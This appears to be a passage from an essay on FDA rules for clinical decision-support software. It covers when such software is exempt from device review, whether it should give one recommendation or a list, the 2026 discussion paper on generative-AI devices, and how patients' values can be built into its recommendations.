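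American regulation has given developers a reason to offer several options. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software for health professionals doesn't count as a medical device, so it can reach the market without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the current guidance, lists four criteria for this exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as continuous glucose readings. It must use ordinary medical information, support or provide recommendations to a professional, and let that professional independently review the basis for those recommendations.

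The FDA has changed its reading of the criterion about recommendations. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) quotes the 2022 guidance, which treated software as a device if it gave "a single, specific, selected output or solution rather than a list of options". The FDA removed this wording in January 2026. Software that gives a specific directive still fails the criterion, but the agency says it doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

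The law firm Covington explains that the old policy seemed to require a list even when only one treatment made sense, and notes that the new guidance doesn't define "clinically appropriate". Without a definition, a developer could settle the trade-off according to their own values when deciding which treatments are appropriate. In the worked example, a developer who thinks that only survival counts could say that A is the only appropriate treatment, while most doctors would probably want to discuss B and C as well.

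A list of treatments isn't necessarily neutral either. The guidance accepts a prioritised list, so software that ranked drugs by survival alone could meet the criterion about recommendations and still be open to McDougall's objection. One of the FDA's examples of acceptable software recommends a treatment plan for cognitive impairment using the patient's preferences as an input, and its recommendation may reflect the patient's values better than a ranked list that ignores them.

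The rules also treat software for patients differently from software for professionals. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients or their carers meets the definition of a device. A program that helps a patient explore treatments at home could therefore face requirements that the same program for her doctor would avoid, although other FDA policies exempt some low-risk tools. To help doctors review the advice, the guidance recommends a plain-language description of the software's methods, data and testing. It doesn't specifically recommend explaining how the software weighs one outcome against another, though a description of its logic could include this.

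FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists the January guidance as final. In August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper ranks risk by how strongly the software directs or takes an action and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. In the examples given in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a heart-risk score is non-directive, but urging someone to seek emergency care is directive, and adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make it less so.

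Under this approach, a list of treatments with their expected results would presumably count as less directive than a single recommendation, and so might need less evidence. But Covington points out that the paper doesn't say how much scrutiny each level of risk would bring. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is not guidance and doesn't propose a change of policy. In *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026), Taylor reports that the agency plans to draft advice on generative AI over the coming year. By early November it had received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

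### When one recommendation is enough

If one treatment dominates all the others on the outcomes the patient cares about, she has no trade-off to make, and the software can recommend it.

Leaving the trade-off to the patient or doctor is harder in an emergency. A patient in septic shock may be unconscious, and a doctor who needs a vasopressor dose now can't spend ten minutes comparing five. One clear recommendation is easier to act on than a table, but the doctor also has less time to notice a mistake. The FDA guidance warns that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, increases when a decision is urgent. For this reason, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't qualify for the exemption. A sepsis system for such decisions would remain a device whether it offered one dose or several.

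In such cases, people have to settle the trade-off in advance. A hospital can publish the weights or limits its software uses and let doctors and patient groups challenge them. A patient with a long illness can say beforehand how much harm or burden she would accept, and her doctor can record her answer where the software will use it. An insulin controller also needs such instructions in advance.

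Some patients have time to choose but would rather not. In the radiotherapy survey by van Hienen and colleagues, most patients wanted to share decisions with their doctor. The others may have wanted to decide alone or to leave the decision to the doctor, and software that required patients to choose would suit only some of them. Walker (2020) argues that choice sometimes has value as a symbol of a patient's equal standing, and that in such cases the opportunity to choose is what matters. A patient who knows she could decide but asks her doctor to do so has had that opportunity.

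If a patient doesn't want to compare five treatments, the doctor still needs some basis for deciding on her behalf. She may be happy to answer one question, such as how many treatment days a month she can manage. If she says five, only C and D remain, and the doctor can recommend C because survival is six points higher with C than with D. If she has no view on that either, the doctor can use the default weights, which favor B, and tell her that another patient might reasonably choose differently.
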